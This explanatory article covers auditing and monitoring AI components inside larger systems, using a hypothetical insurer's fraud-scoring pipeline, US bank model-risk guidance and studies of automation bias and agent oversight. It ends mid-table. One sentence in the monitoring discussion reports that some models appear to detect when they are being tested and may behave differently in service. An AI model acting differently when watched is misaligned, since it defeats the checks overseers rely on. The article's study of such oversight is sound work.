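# How organisations audit and reopen trusted AI components inside larger systems

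## What it means to audit, accept and reopen an AI component

An AI component is a model, or a part built on a model, whose output another part of a larger system uses. A hospital record may show a risk score beside a patient's name. A police database may return faces that resemble a photograph, and a recruiter's software may rank applications with a language model that the software's maker rents from another company. In each case somebody decided the component was good enough to rely on. Auditing and related practices give reasons for that decision and check whether those reasons still hold. Reopening a component means examining it again after the organisation has accepted it.

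Accountants, software engineers and product-testing laboratories have done comparable work for decades, but the practice is newer in AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025 with more than 250 participants. It found few proven methods and no settled vocabulary; one participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

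A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 household claims a month. A data feed supplies the policy record, the claimant's history and the repair estimate for each claim. A rented language model, working from a written prompt, turns the claimant's account into a few fields, such as the cause of the damage. Another model then scores the claim from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles past claims that turned out to be fraudulent. The insurer immediately pays claims that score below a threshold of 70 and sends the rest to a clerk, who pays, asks for more papers or calls in an investigator. The pipeline is this whole chain of data, models, software and people, from claim form to payment or refusal.

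### A sound model in a failing system

Suppose that 2% of the claims, 200 a month, are fraudulent. At a threshold of 70, the pipeline flags 160 of them, along with 490 of the 9,800 honest claims. Those 490 are false positives, cases that a component flags even though the condition it checks for is absent. The clerks open all 650 files and find fraud in about a quarter of them.

Now a manager lowers the threshold to 60 to catch more fraud, without changing the model. The pipeline flags 180 fraudulent claims instead of 160, but false positives rise to 1,176, so only 13% of the files the clerks receive are fraudulent. The clerks have twice as many files to review in the same hours.

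Other parts of the system can also fail without anyone noticing. The firm that supplies repair estimates switches from pounds to pence, so a £900 repair arrives as 90,000. Someone shortens the prompt, and the language model stops distinguishing burst pipes from floods. The serving software, which runs the model and passes on its output, times out under load and returns a score of zero, so the insurer pays the claim. Or a clerk stops reading the papers and treats a score of 85 as a final decision. A test of the scoring model on last year's claims would give the same good result before and after each of these faults.

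That test is model-level, meaning it measures whether the scores separate fraudulent claims from honest ones. A system-level test sends claims through the whole pipeline and measures what the clerks do with a high score and what happens to the claimants, including how long honest people wait. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that failures can start in data collection or where subsystems connect, and that a benchmark score for the model doesn't reveal them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining one piece in isolation. That paper is about the companies that build the most capable AI models, but the insurer can make the same mistake with a much simpler model.

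Model-level tests are still worth running. They cost less, and if the scores are noise, no clerk downstream can make them useful. They also help to locate a fault. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, advise auditors to identify the parts involved in a failure, reproduce it, and say which interactions they could not test. At the insurer, this could mean sending a hundred old claims through a copy of the pipeline and comparing the values at every join with those on record.

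The rented language model is harder to audit because the insurer can't look inside it. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 audit requirements from published research, then added one on outside suppliers after two practitioners pointed out that it was missing. That requirement means an auditor must list the external models, data and services that a system depends on, and state how much limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion.

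### Validation, monitoring, audit and assurance

Four words cover most of the checking, and people often use them loosely.

| Activity | Who does it | When | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation: testing whether a component does what it is meant to do, for a stated use | Testers at the developer or the user organisation, preferably not the people who built it | Before first use and after changes | A test report with results against pass marks |
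| Monitoring: repeated measurement of a component in use | The team that runs the pipeline | Throughout use | Logs, charts, alerts |
| Audit: an examination against stated criteria | Someone other than the people who built or run the component | At a chosen point, often after release | Findings, with their scope and limits |
| Assurance: the evidence and argument that justify reliance | The organisation that relies on the component, drawing on all of the above | From design to retirement | A file that links each claim to its evidence |

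Validation needs a statement precise enough for a test to show it is false. "The model detects fraud" is too vague. The insurer might instead write that, for household claims filed through its website and at a threshold of 70, the pipeline flags at least 75% of fraudulent claims and at most 6% of honest ones. The two percentages are acceptance criteria, and the rest of the sentence states the conditions under which they apply. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence gathered under one kind of change does not carry over to another. For example, a model that works when fields are missing may still fail on a new type of insurance claim.

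An audit depends just as much on its criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues show this with COMPAS, a tool US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that the tool treated Black defendants worse. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group.

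The insurer could face the same dispute. Suppose it has 5,000 claims from the north, of which 3% are fraudulent, and 5,000 from the south, of which 1% are. In both regions, the pipeline catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, so an auditor who compares false positive rates finds equal treatment. But about one in three flagged claims in the north is fraudulent, compared with about one in seven in the south. A second auditor, working correctly from the same data, would find a fault if they wanted a flag to indicate the same probability of fraud in both regions.

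Researchers disagree about the boundary between audit and assurance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw on accounting to distinguish the two. They define an audit as an examination of a system's outputs, mostly after release, to look for faults. Assurance includes that examination but also covers how people designed and built the system, continues throughout the system's life, and involves working with those people on repairs. Brundage and colleagues define "auditing" more broadly, to include a company's governance and how it makes safety decisions. A buyer who hears that a component "passed an audit" therefore has to ask what the auditor examined.

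### Who examines, and how much they can see

At the insurer, internal validators test the scoring model and the pipeline around it. Banks have made this a formal job, separate from building the model. Internal auditors check whether the validators did the work, whether anyone acted on the findings, and whether the threshold in use is the one management approved. An outside auditor comes from another firm, under contract. Unlike the others, a regulator may have the legal power to demand records or order a change.

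Internal staff know the system well but may have reasons to go easy on it. Outside auditors are freer to judge it, though they may never see the data they need. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to state in every audit who chose and paid them and whether they helped build the system. They also distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access only lets an auditor submit inputs and look at outputs. White-box access lets the auditor see the model's internal numbers. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, documents, data and internal test results. For the insurer's auditor, this would matter more than the model's numbers because it includes the threshold and the prompt.

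Outside researchers, journalists and ordinary users usually have black-box access at best. Vadlamani and colleagues still count them as auditors, because they can encounter behaviour that never appears in a controlled test.

### What tests before release leave open

Validation before release uses claims the insurer already has. It can't include claims from next winter's storms, or from a repair firm that has worked out which invoices go through without a query. It also can't show how a clerk will treat the scores after a year in which most of them were sensible.

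Rao and colleagues note that testers work in controlled settings and that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so one good run is weak evidence about the next. Some models have also shown signs of detecting that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in service. Vadlamani and colleagues add that users change their behaviour in response to a system's output, and that competitive pressure gives developers reason to chase high scores on familiar benchmarks. They cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as a warning that a manufacturer who knows the terms of a test can cheat on it.

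None of this work shows how often a careful test misses a serious fault. Rao and colleagues drew on workshop notes and 87 papers, and Vadlamani and colleagues wrote a position paper. Their work supports the case for continued checking but does not measure how much checking is enough.

### From acceptance to a trigger

Accepting a component means that someone signs off on its use. The insurer's head of claims reads the validation report, agrees to the threshold and lets the pipeline run. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to include validity conditions, because a finding that was accurate when made can become misleading within days or weeks. They also want a finding to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. For the insurer, the conditions might be that the pipeline handles only household claims, the threshold stays at 70, the language model stays at a named version, and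 floods make up no more than a tenth of claims.

Once routine use begins, if the scores look reasonable, people focus on them and stop thinking about how they are produced. This is known as black-boxing. People need a trigger to start asking again how the scores are produced. A trigger can be an event, a change or a measurement, and there are four kinds.

The simplest trigger for reviewing an AI component is a scheduled date. For example, an insurer might review a model every January, even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a fault that starts in February could continue for eleven months before the next review.

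Monitoring can detect a change in performance, but the insurer has to decide beforehand how large a change is too large. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners ask for such limits, and they still list what should trigger a re-evaluation as an open question. Owotogbe and colleagues add that someone should check an automated alert before treating it as evidence, since the monitoring software can also be wrong.

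Monitoring most often aims to catch drift, a change over time in a component's inputs, behaviour or performance. Sometimes the inputs change. After a wet autumn, for example, floods go from 5% of the insurer's claims to 30%, but the model was trained on very few flood claims. A flood claim with a given set of facts is no more likely to be fraudulent than before, but the model now has to assess many more claims of a kind it was always weak on. A daily count of claims by cause would reveal this within a week or so.

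Sometimes the relation between inputs and outcomes changes instead. Suppose fraud used to cluster in the first month of a policy, and the model learned to score new policies high. Fraudsters notice and start waiting until the fourth month. The mix of policy ages hardly moves, so the daily counts look normal, but a claim in month four is now much more likely to be fraudulent than its score suggests. To detect this, the insurer needs outcomes from claims that someone has investigated and settled. Rao and colleagues point out that such labels often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. The insurer also investigates only claims that the pipeline has flagged, so it learns almost nothing about fraud among those it paid automatically. It could investigate a small random sample of low-scoring claims, though this would bother some honest people.

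The third kind of trigger is a known change to the component or its use, such as retraining the model, changing a threshold or prompt, or deciding to use the same model for car insurance. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations keep prompts and safety settings under version control and record who made each edit and when. Otherwise, a prompt edit may affect claimants without the validators knowing about it.

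The remaining kind is a report from outside the team that runs the component, such as a customer complaint, a researcher's published test, or another company's disclosure of a failure in a similar product. Owotogbe and colleagues would also reopen a conclusion when someone reports a new method of attack. These reports can expose faults that the insurer never thought to measure, but they tend to come after the harm, and only if somebody was in a position to notice it.

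The four kinds work best together. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, responding to releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically.

### Re-examination and decision

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. A loan officer passes on the complaint, and the bank opens a review. The reviewers need to know which version of the model was running that day, with which prompt and settings, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads. A review can therefore stall before anyone tests anything.

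If the insurer has good records, it can replay the disputed claims, find the faulty part, and work out which conclusions from the original validation still stand. It then has five options. It can keep the component as it is, if the complaint is unfounded or the fault tolerable. It can restrict the component, for example by sending all flood claims straight to a clerk. It can repair the component, which may mean restoring the old prompt and leaving the model alone. It can also replace the component with another model, or withdraw it and have people read every claim. During the examination, the insurer may also pause the pipeline or go back to an earlier version. Owotogbe and colleagues say an organisation should decide in advance who may approve continued use when it cannot fully fix a problem, and should repeat the failed test after any repair.

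How well such rules work in practice is less clear. In the survey behind them, 128 practitioners gave 5,504 ratings, 81% of which expressed agreement. But about four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and nobody has yet tried the full set of rules in real audits. Workload also affects the decision. If the insurer withdraws its scoring model, its clerks will have to handle 10,000 files a month instead of 650, so the insurer has a strong reason to keep a component whose faults it knows.

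## How people and organisations stop checking a component that works

In their first weeks with the pipeline, the insurer's clerks compare each fraud score with the papers and argue about the odd ones. A year later they read the score and move on to the next file without checking it. Someone watching them work would struggle to tell whether they have grown careless or have learned, correctly, that the scores are usually good.

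### Success hides the workings

The best-known account of black-boxing is in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999) by the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour. He describes an overhead projector in a lecture. While it works, the people in the room look at the picture on the wall, and the projector hardly exists for them. When it breaks down, repairers adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, and everyone remembers that the projector has parts, each with its own job. Latour counts it as going from zero parts to one to many. Each part is itself a black box that somebody could open.

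Latour calls this "reversible blackboxing" and draws it as seven steps. The elements start out unrelated. People bring them together for a purpose, come to depend on them and line them up until they work as one thing, which its users eventually stop noticing. A crisis moves the assembly back through these steps. People may then find that what they took for a single device is several, and that the parts don't fit together well. After the repair, the assembly becomes a black box again.

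Black-boxing differs from the black-box access that limits an outside auditor, because the insurer's own staff could look up the threshold and the prompt at any time but have no reason to.

Everyone in the room can see when the projector fails, but many AI components go on producing plausible numbers after something has gone wrong. When a timeout gives a claim a score of zero, nobody at the insurer calls a repairer. Hospitals that kept an old model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also went on receiving scores. People reopen a black box after a breakdown only if they can see the breakdown, and with a scoring model somebody usually has to arrange in advance for failures to be visible.

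### Assumptions inside a banker's tools

In her Boston College dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, Callen Anthony (2018) examined why one team stops looking inside its tools while another in the same building continues to, a difference that Latour's projector doesn't explain. She spent two years on an ethnographic study of an investment bank, observing how people used technology and comparing how different groups validated what their tools produced.

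Her starting point is that such tools increasingly contain assumptions that workers used to make for themselves. Suppose a tool values a company that will pay its owners £10 million next year. It divides that sum by the gap between the yearly return investors require, say 8%, and the rate at which the payments will grow, say 2%. The answer is £167 million, but it rises to £200 million if growth is 3%. A banker who used to choose the growth rate by hand knew how much the valuation depended on it, while one who receives only the final figure may not know that anybody chose a growth rate.

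Bankers also have little to test such a figure against. Anthony was interested in validation where neither a theory nor a physical mechanism can show whether a result is right. An engineer who doubts a calculation can load a beam until it bends, whereas a banker has to wait until the company is sold, and even then the buyer and seller may well have used similar tools to agree on the price. The main check left is to examine the tool's reasoning, which takes time and some willingness to ask awkward questions.

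Another of Anthony's essays sets out a theoretical model in which status affects whether workers try to understand the assumptions in a new technology. For example, a junior analyst might hesitate to question a spreadsheet that a senior partner trusts. Anthony's remaining essay follows one group over time and identifies departures as a cause of changes in how the group used its technology. This kind of ethnography can show how habits form but not how common they are. Still, it gives organisations a reason to pay attention when people leave. At the insurer, the clerk who remembers why the threshold is 70 may be the only person who would notice that 70 no longer makes sense. When she resigns, her colleagues could lose that knowledge for good, or her replacement could ask why the threshold is 70.

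### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists distinguish two problems that can arise when a person works with a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output against other evidence. Complacency is checking less because the machine has usually been right. For example, a clerk handling a claim might have a fraud score of 85 on the screen and a repair invoice in the file. If she never opens the invoice, she is complacent. If she reads it, sees that it supports the claimant, and still refuses the claim because of the score, she shows automation bias.

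Giving people more time may not solve either problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that research on time pressure has given conflicting results, perhaps because the effect depends on the task.

Researchers can measure automation bias by asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. If someone then switches from a right answer to a wrong one, the machine's output is the likely cause. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, clinicians who would be wrong in 20 cases out of 100 without the software would be wrong in about 25 if it gave them wrong advice.

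*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to follow bad advice that contradicted the participant's first answer was 9.0% among the public (143 cases) and 3.9% among the cadets (20 cases).

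The cadets' training may not explain their caution, because the researchers couldn't assign people at random to West Point, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Twenty cases is also a small number to draw conclusions from. Whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not similarly reduce their reluctance to follow good advice, known as algorithm aversion. This matters in practice because a clerk who ignores every score will never be misled by one, but she will also pay fraudulent claims that the model had correctly flagged.

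The experiment covered only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and not errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Omissions may be the larger worry for the insurer, because no clerk sees a claim that scores below the threshold.

The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI when the correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. An insurer that lets clerks accept a score with one click but requires a written paragraph to overrule it therefore pushes them towards accepting the score, even if their training tells them to judge independently.

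Studies do not always find automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts working on tasks from their own field, and other studies with experts and realistic tasks found a much weaker effect. Some of the reported bias may therefore come from participants who had no reason to check. This is reassuring about experts who care about the result, but less so about clerks who process hundreds of files a week.

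### Approving less and interrupting more

Experiments usually observe people only briefly, but habits take longer to form. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a rare large-scale study of such habits. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. By default, the user has to approve each action, but they can switch on automatic approval.

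More experienced users used full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so the rise in automatic approval is not clear evidence of complacency. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions were measured per turn, which is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stop. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

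Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners read each proposed action and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation better than carelessness, because users who were losing interest should approve more and interrupt less.

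Figures from Anthropic's staff also suggest that some of the trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself classified the tasks and judged whether they had succeeded, so an independent check would be useful.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more human input. The default settings also push beginners towards approving each step. Some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals, because a beginner who dislikes a proposed command can refuse it when asked, whereas someone who has switched on automatic approval has to interrupt.

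Part of the apparent change may also come from comparing different people. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have supervised the agent differently from the beginning.

People also interrupt for many reasons, so the interruption rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes they catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, again classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had enough help to carry on alone. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 12 turns out of 100 and the user interrupts 9 times. That 9% rate could mean the user caught nine mistakes, or caught three and stopped six slow runs. To tell good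 supervision from bad, Anthropic would need to know how many mistakes users let through, and whether that number rises or falls with experience.

Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and the results give more cause for concern. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is probably true, but it means people can check less because a task is long, even when it isn't safe.

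Programming also makes it unusually easy to learn what to trust, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A claims clerk who wrongly refuses an honest claim has no such test to reveal the mistake. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower, or take another form, where checking an output requires as much expertise as producing it.

### Checks that leave no record

An organisation can stop checking even while its employees believe they are being careful. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the official watchdog over the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found something close to this in 2026. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov (2026), the watchdog examined five AI uses, all already in operation, that help the IRS select its workload. Federal rules class all five as high-impact. The IRS had 225 AI uses on its inventory in December 2025.

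The IRS had no documented impact assessment for two of the five AI uses. These assessments record what a system is for, how good its data are and whom it might affect. The IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. It also had no records of data-quality testing for four of the five. Program managers and data scientists told the watchdog that their teams had checked the data and judged them fit for use, though the checks and records varied from one use to another.

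The teams may well have made checks they didn't record, and five uses are too few to tell how the other 220 would fare. But nobody else can base a decision on a check that only the person who made it remembers. Without a record, a new manager can't see which data the team tested, what it found, or whether the data have changed since. In the one use with good records, the team had also documented its validation, its oversight and how it handled changes, so a reviewer would at least have somewhere to start.

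The five models drew on the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse. The warehouse's internal web page advises users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Anyone who treats the warehouse as a black box can easily miss this warning, because they have no reason to read the page.

The managers responsible agreed that standard documentation helps but said they had not prioritised baseline data-quality procedures. They also said that, as of July 2026, the Treasury had not given them guidance on implementing the federal rules. Those rules, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI and require them to stop using any AI function that falls short. The IRS accepted both of the watchdog's recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data-quality checks on 13 July and would finish the missing assessments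 by November 2026.

The IRS has an AI governance policy that calls for processes to document and monitor AI uses, including independent reviews of every high-impact use. But reviewers can't check tools they don't know about. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found several AI tools missing from the IRS's inventory that officials said were helping to build criminal tax cases. For more than a quarter of the uses that were in the inventory, the IRS had not stated what benefit it expected from the AI, which makes it hard to judge whether those tools still do their job.

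### When less checking is reasonable

Requiring people to check everything also has drawbacks. Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action of an agent, because they "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells such agents and gains from less friction, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A clerk who must sign off thousands of nearly faultless results will probably end up signing without reading them.

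The insurer can estimate when a check is worth making. Suppose a clerk needs £5 worth of time to compare the language model's record of the cause of damage with the claimant's account, and a wrong record costs the insurer £400 on average. Checking saves money if more than 1.25% of records are wrong (£5 divided by £400). If the model is wrong in 0.5% of claims, checking all 10,000 claims a month costs £50,000 and prevents £20,000 of losses, even if the clerks catch every error. At an error rate of 3%, the same £50,000 prevents £120,000 of losses.

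A reliable component deserves less scrutiny, but the insurer needs the error rate to calculate how much checking is enough, and it can learn that rate only by checking. If it stops checking altogether, it keeps relying on last year's rate.

The insurer could solve much of this by checking a random sample of 300 claims a month, for £1,500. If 1% of records were wrong, a sample that size would contain no errors only about one time in twenty. A clean sample is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1% and that checking every claim would waste money. This assumes that the clerks checking the sample read properly and would recognise an error.

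A clean sample is much weaker evidence about uncommon claims. If floods make up 5% of claims, the sample will contain about 15 of them. Even if the model got 18% of flood claims wrong, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding no errors in those 15. The insurer can deal with this by deliberately sampling more flood claims. Checking 300 of the month's 500 flood claims would cost about £1,400 more, which is a lot to spend every month but reasonable in the month after someone has edited the prompt.

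## Bank models: validation before use and monitoring afterwards

An insurer that samples its own records has to decide how often to check them. American banks have had guidance on this from their regulators since 2011. It covers a model's whole life, from when the bank first lists it to when the bank decides to rebuild it.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers know it as SR 11-7, after the number of the letter that came with it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance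 keeps most of the steps but drops the yearly review and much of the pressure to comply.

Both texts deal with "model risk", the harm that can follow when a bank acts on a model's output. The model may contain an error, or the bank may use a sound model for the wrong job, such as scoring small businesses with a model built for households.

### Listing, rating and testing a model

A bank might score car loan applicants by estimating how likely they are to default (stop repaying) within two years.

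The bank first enters the score in its model inventory. Under SR 11-7, the entry listed the model's purpose, any limits on its use, the data and other models that fed it, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. It also gave how long the bank expected the model to stay valid, which is similar to the expiry Brundage and colleagues want for audit findings. In SR 26-2, the agencies describe an inventory as common industry practice and ask only for enough information to understand the risks.

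Next the bank rates the model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the output, say $2 billion of car loans. Purpose is what the output is used for, and a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. If a model is immaterial, such as a forecast of how many customers will visit a branch, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and notice if it becomes more important. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) likewise matches the depth of validation to the risk, with a basic comparison of outcomes and periodic monitoring for low-risk models. One weakness is that the bank rates its own models and has less work to do if it rates them low.

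Rating each model separately can also hide a shared fault. If the car-loan score, the mortgage score and the bank's loss forecast all use the same unemployment forecast, a mistake in it affects all three. The agencies therefore want banks to consider risk across models as well.

Validators then examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design makes sense. They ask why the developers chose its inputs and whether the loans in the training data resemble the loans the bank makes now. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the score moves. If a 1% rise in an applicant's income cuts the score from 640 to 590, the model is probably unstable. In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that checking the underlying theory won't suit every model. They suggest measures of interpretability, which show how the inputs affect the output, or a comparison with another model. These alternatives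 help with machine-learning models, which often have no theory to check.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened. One form of it, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use. If the model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, and the number should fall between roughly 173 and 227 in 19 cases out of 20. If 260 borrowers default, the validators need to find out whether the developers left something out. But that range assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so the number of defaults can fall outside the range even when the model is reasonable.

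Such a result takes two years, so in SR 11-7 the agencies recommended adding early-warning measures, which for a car loan might be payments missed in the first three months. They did not accept these measures as a substitute for the full back-test.

### Effective challenge and internal audit

These tests do little good if nobody can make the developers act on the results. The agencies call for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. In SR 11-7 they said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the car-loan score has poor incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics isn't competent to judge it. A validator with neither problem may still lack influence if the report goes to a junior manager who ignores it. The agencies suggested looking for cases in which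 a bank had changed a model because of a validation.

SR 11-7 also noted that a model's users may be poor at challenging it because they tend to question results that hurt them and accept results that help them. The head of car lending will complain about a score that turns away good customers, but probably not about one that approves too many bad ones, at least until those customers stop paying. Users may even decide that a model carries little risk because its decisions have made money, so they have a financial motive, as well as habit, for treating it as a black box. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7, therefore stressed validation during good economic times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic.

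SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge and still calls for challengers with expertise, independence and standing. It adds that good validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is mostly a change of emphasis, because SR 11-7 already told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. However, SR 26-2 omits the earlier advice to tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

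As at the insurer, internal auditors check the validators' work rather than validating the score again. At a bank, this includes checking whether the inventory is complete and whether the validators were free to object. Under SR 11-7, auditors who had helped with a validation were not supposed to assess the overall system, since they would have been reviewing their own work. SR 26-2 keeps the general division between validation and audit. An auditor can still give a clean report on a system that has approved a bad model if everyone followed the procedure but the validators missed the fault.

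### Using a model before validation is complete

Sometimes a bank wants to use a model before the validators have finished. SR 11-7 gave a shortage of data as one reason, for example when a type of loan is too new to have had any defaults. The bank was supposed to record the gap, inform users and senior managers, and add other controls. Risk staff could grant a temporary exception, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation. If the validators had already found serious faults, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolved the faults.

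SR 26-2 gives an urgent business need as its example. The bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and choose suitable controls. For the car-loan score, it might approve no more than 500 loans a month and have a loan officer read each file. The new text doesn't mention a deadline, so the bank has to set its own if it wants to keep a temporary exception from becoming permanent.

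### Validating a vendor's model without its code

Banks also buy models from firms that won't show them the code. Both texts apply the same principles to these products. Under SR 11-7, banks were to require evidence from the vendor showing how it had designed and tested the product and where using it might cause problems. They then had to validate their own use of the product.

A bank can do much of this without seeing the vendor's code. It might submit a batch of invented applicants who differ only in income and see how the scores change. It can rank real applicants with a second model and investigate the cases where the two rankings differ. It can also compare the vendor's scores with later defaults among its own customers.

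These checks have limits. Two vendors may have trained their models on similar credit records and made the same mistake, so agreement between the models can be falsely reassuring, a danger the agencies noted in SR 11-7. Comparing scores with defaults gives better evidence, but only after the bank has lent the money. If the bank lends mostly to farm workers with seasonal pay and the vendor's data contain few of them, the validators would want to know that before the first loan, and they would have to find out from the vendor.

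SR 11-7 also told banks to plan for a vendor withdrawing its product or going out of business. The vendor section of SR 26-2 leaves this out but still tells banks to monitor vendor models and compare their outputs with outcomes.

### Monitoring and the population stability index

Once a model is in use, the bank has to monitor the system around it as well as its scores. Under SR 11-7, this included checking that the data feeds were still accurate and complete, and logging changes to the code. Banks were also supposed to study overrides, cases where a loan officer sets aside the model's output. If officers often overrule the score, or if their decisions consistently turn out better, the model probably needs revision. A low override rate could mean either that the model is good or that officers no longer read the files. SR 26-2 doesn't mention overrides.

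The car-loan bank has to wait two years for complete data on defaults, but it sees this month's scores immediately. Many lenders use these to calculate a population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved since they built the model. The bank divides the original applicants into score bands and records the share in each. It does the same for recent applicants and adds up the following over all the bands:

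PSI = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share hasn't changed contributes zero. When a band's share has changed, the difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so the band contributes a positive amount and a rise in one band can't cancel out a fall in another.

| Score band | Original share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ original) | Contribution |
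|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest scores | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.133 |

Analysts conventionally treat a value below 0.1 as little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a shift to investigate, and a value above 0.25 as a major shift that may require a new model. Some use 0.2 instead of 0.25. At 0.13, the bank would investigate why so many more applicants are getting high scores.

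These limits are conventions. They don't correspond to a fixed chance of a false alarm or to a known increase in bad loans, and neither US text sets a figure. The choice of bands alone can change the result. If the bank merges the two lower bands into one and the two upper bands into another, the original split is 50/50 and the current split is 35/65. The index for the same applicants is then 0.09, which counts as stable.

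The index also depends on sample size, because chance produces some difference between the shares even if nothing has changed. When the original sample is very large, the average index from chance alone is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of recent applicants. With 20 bands and 100 applicants, that is 0.19, enough for a warning. With four bands and 100,000 applicants, it is 0.00003, so an index of 0.05 would show a real shift even though it is unimportant by the usual limits.

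The index also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. If the current shares had been 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, starting from the lowest scores, the index would again have been 0.13, but the bank would have had many more risky applicants instead of fewer.

The index also doesn't show whether the scores are still correct. Suppose borrowers in the four bands used to default at rates of 12%, 6%, 3% and 1%, an average of 5.5%. With the new mix of applicants, the bank would expect an average of 4.15%. But perhaps a credit bureau has stopped passing on some missed payments, so risky borrowers now get high scores. If the top band's true default rate has risen to 3%, the average will be 4.95%, and the bank will lose more than it planned for. An index of 0.13 is consistent with either a real change in applicants or missing data. Checking the data feed could show within days which has happened.

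### From yearly reviews to the bank's own timetable

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
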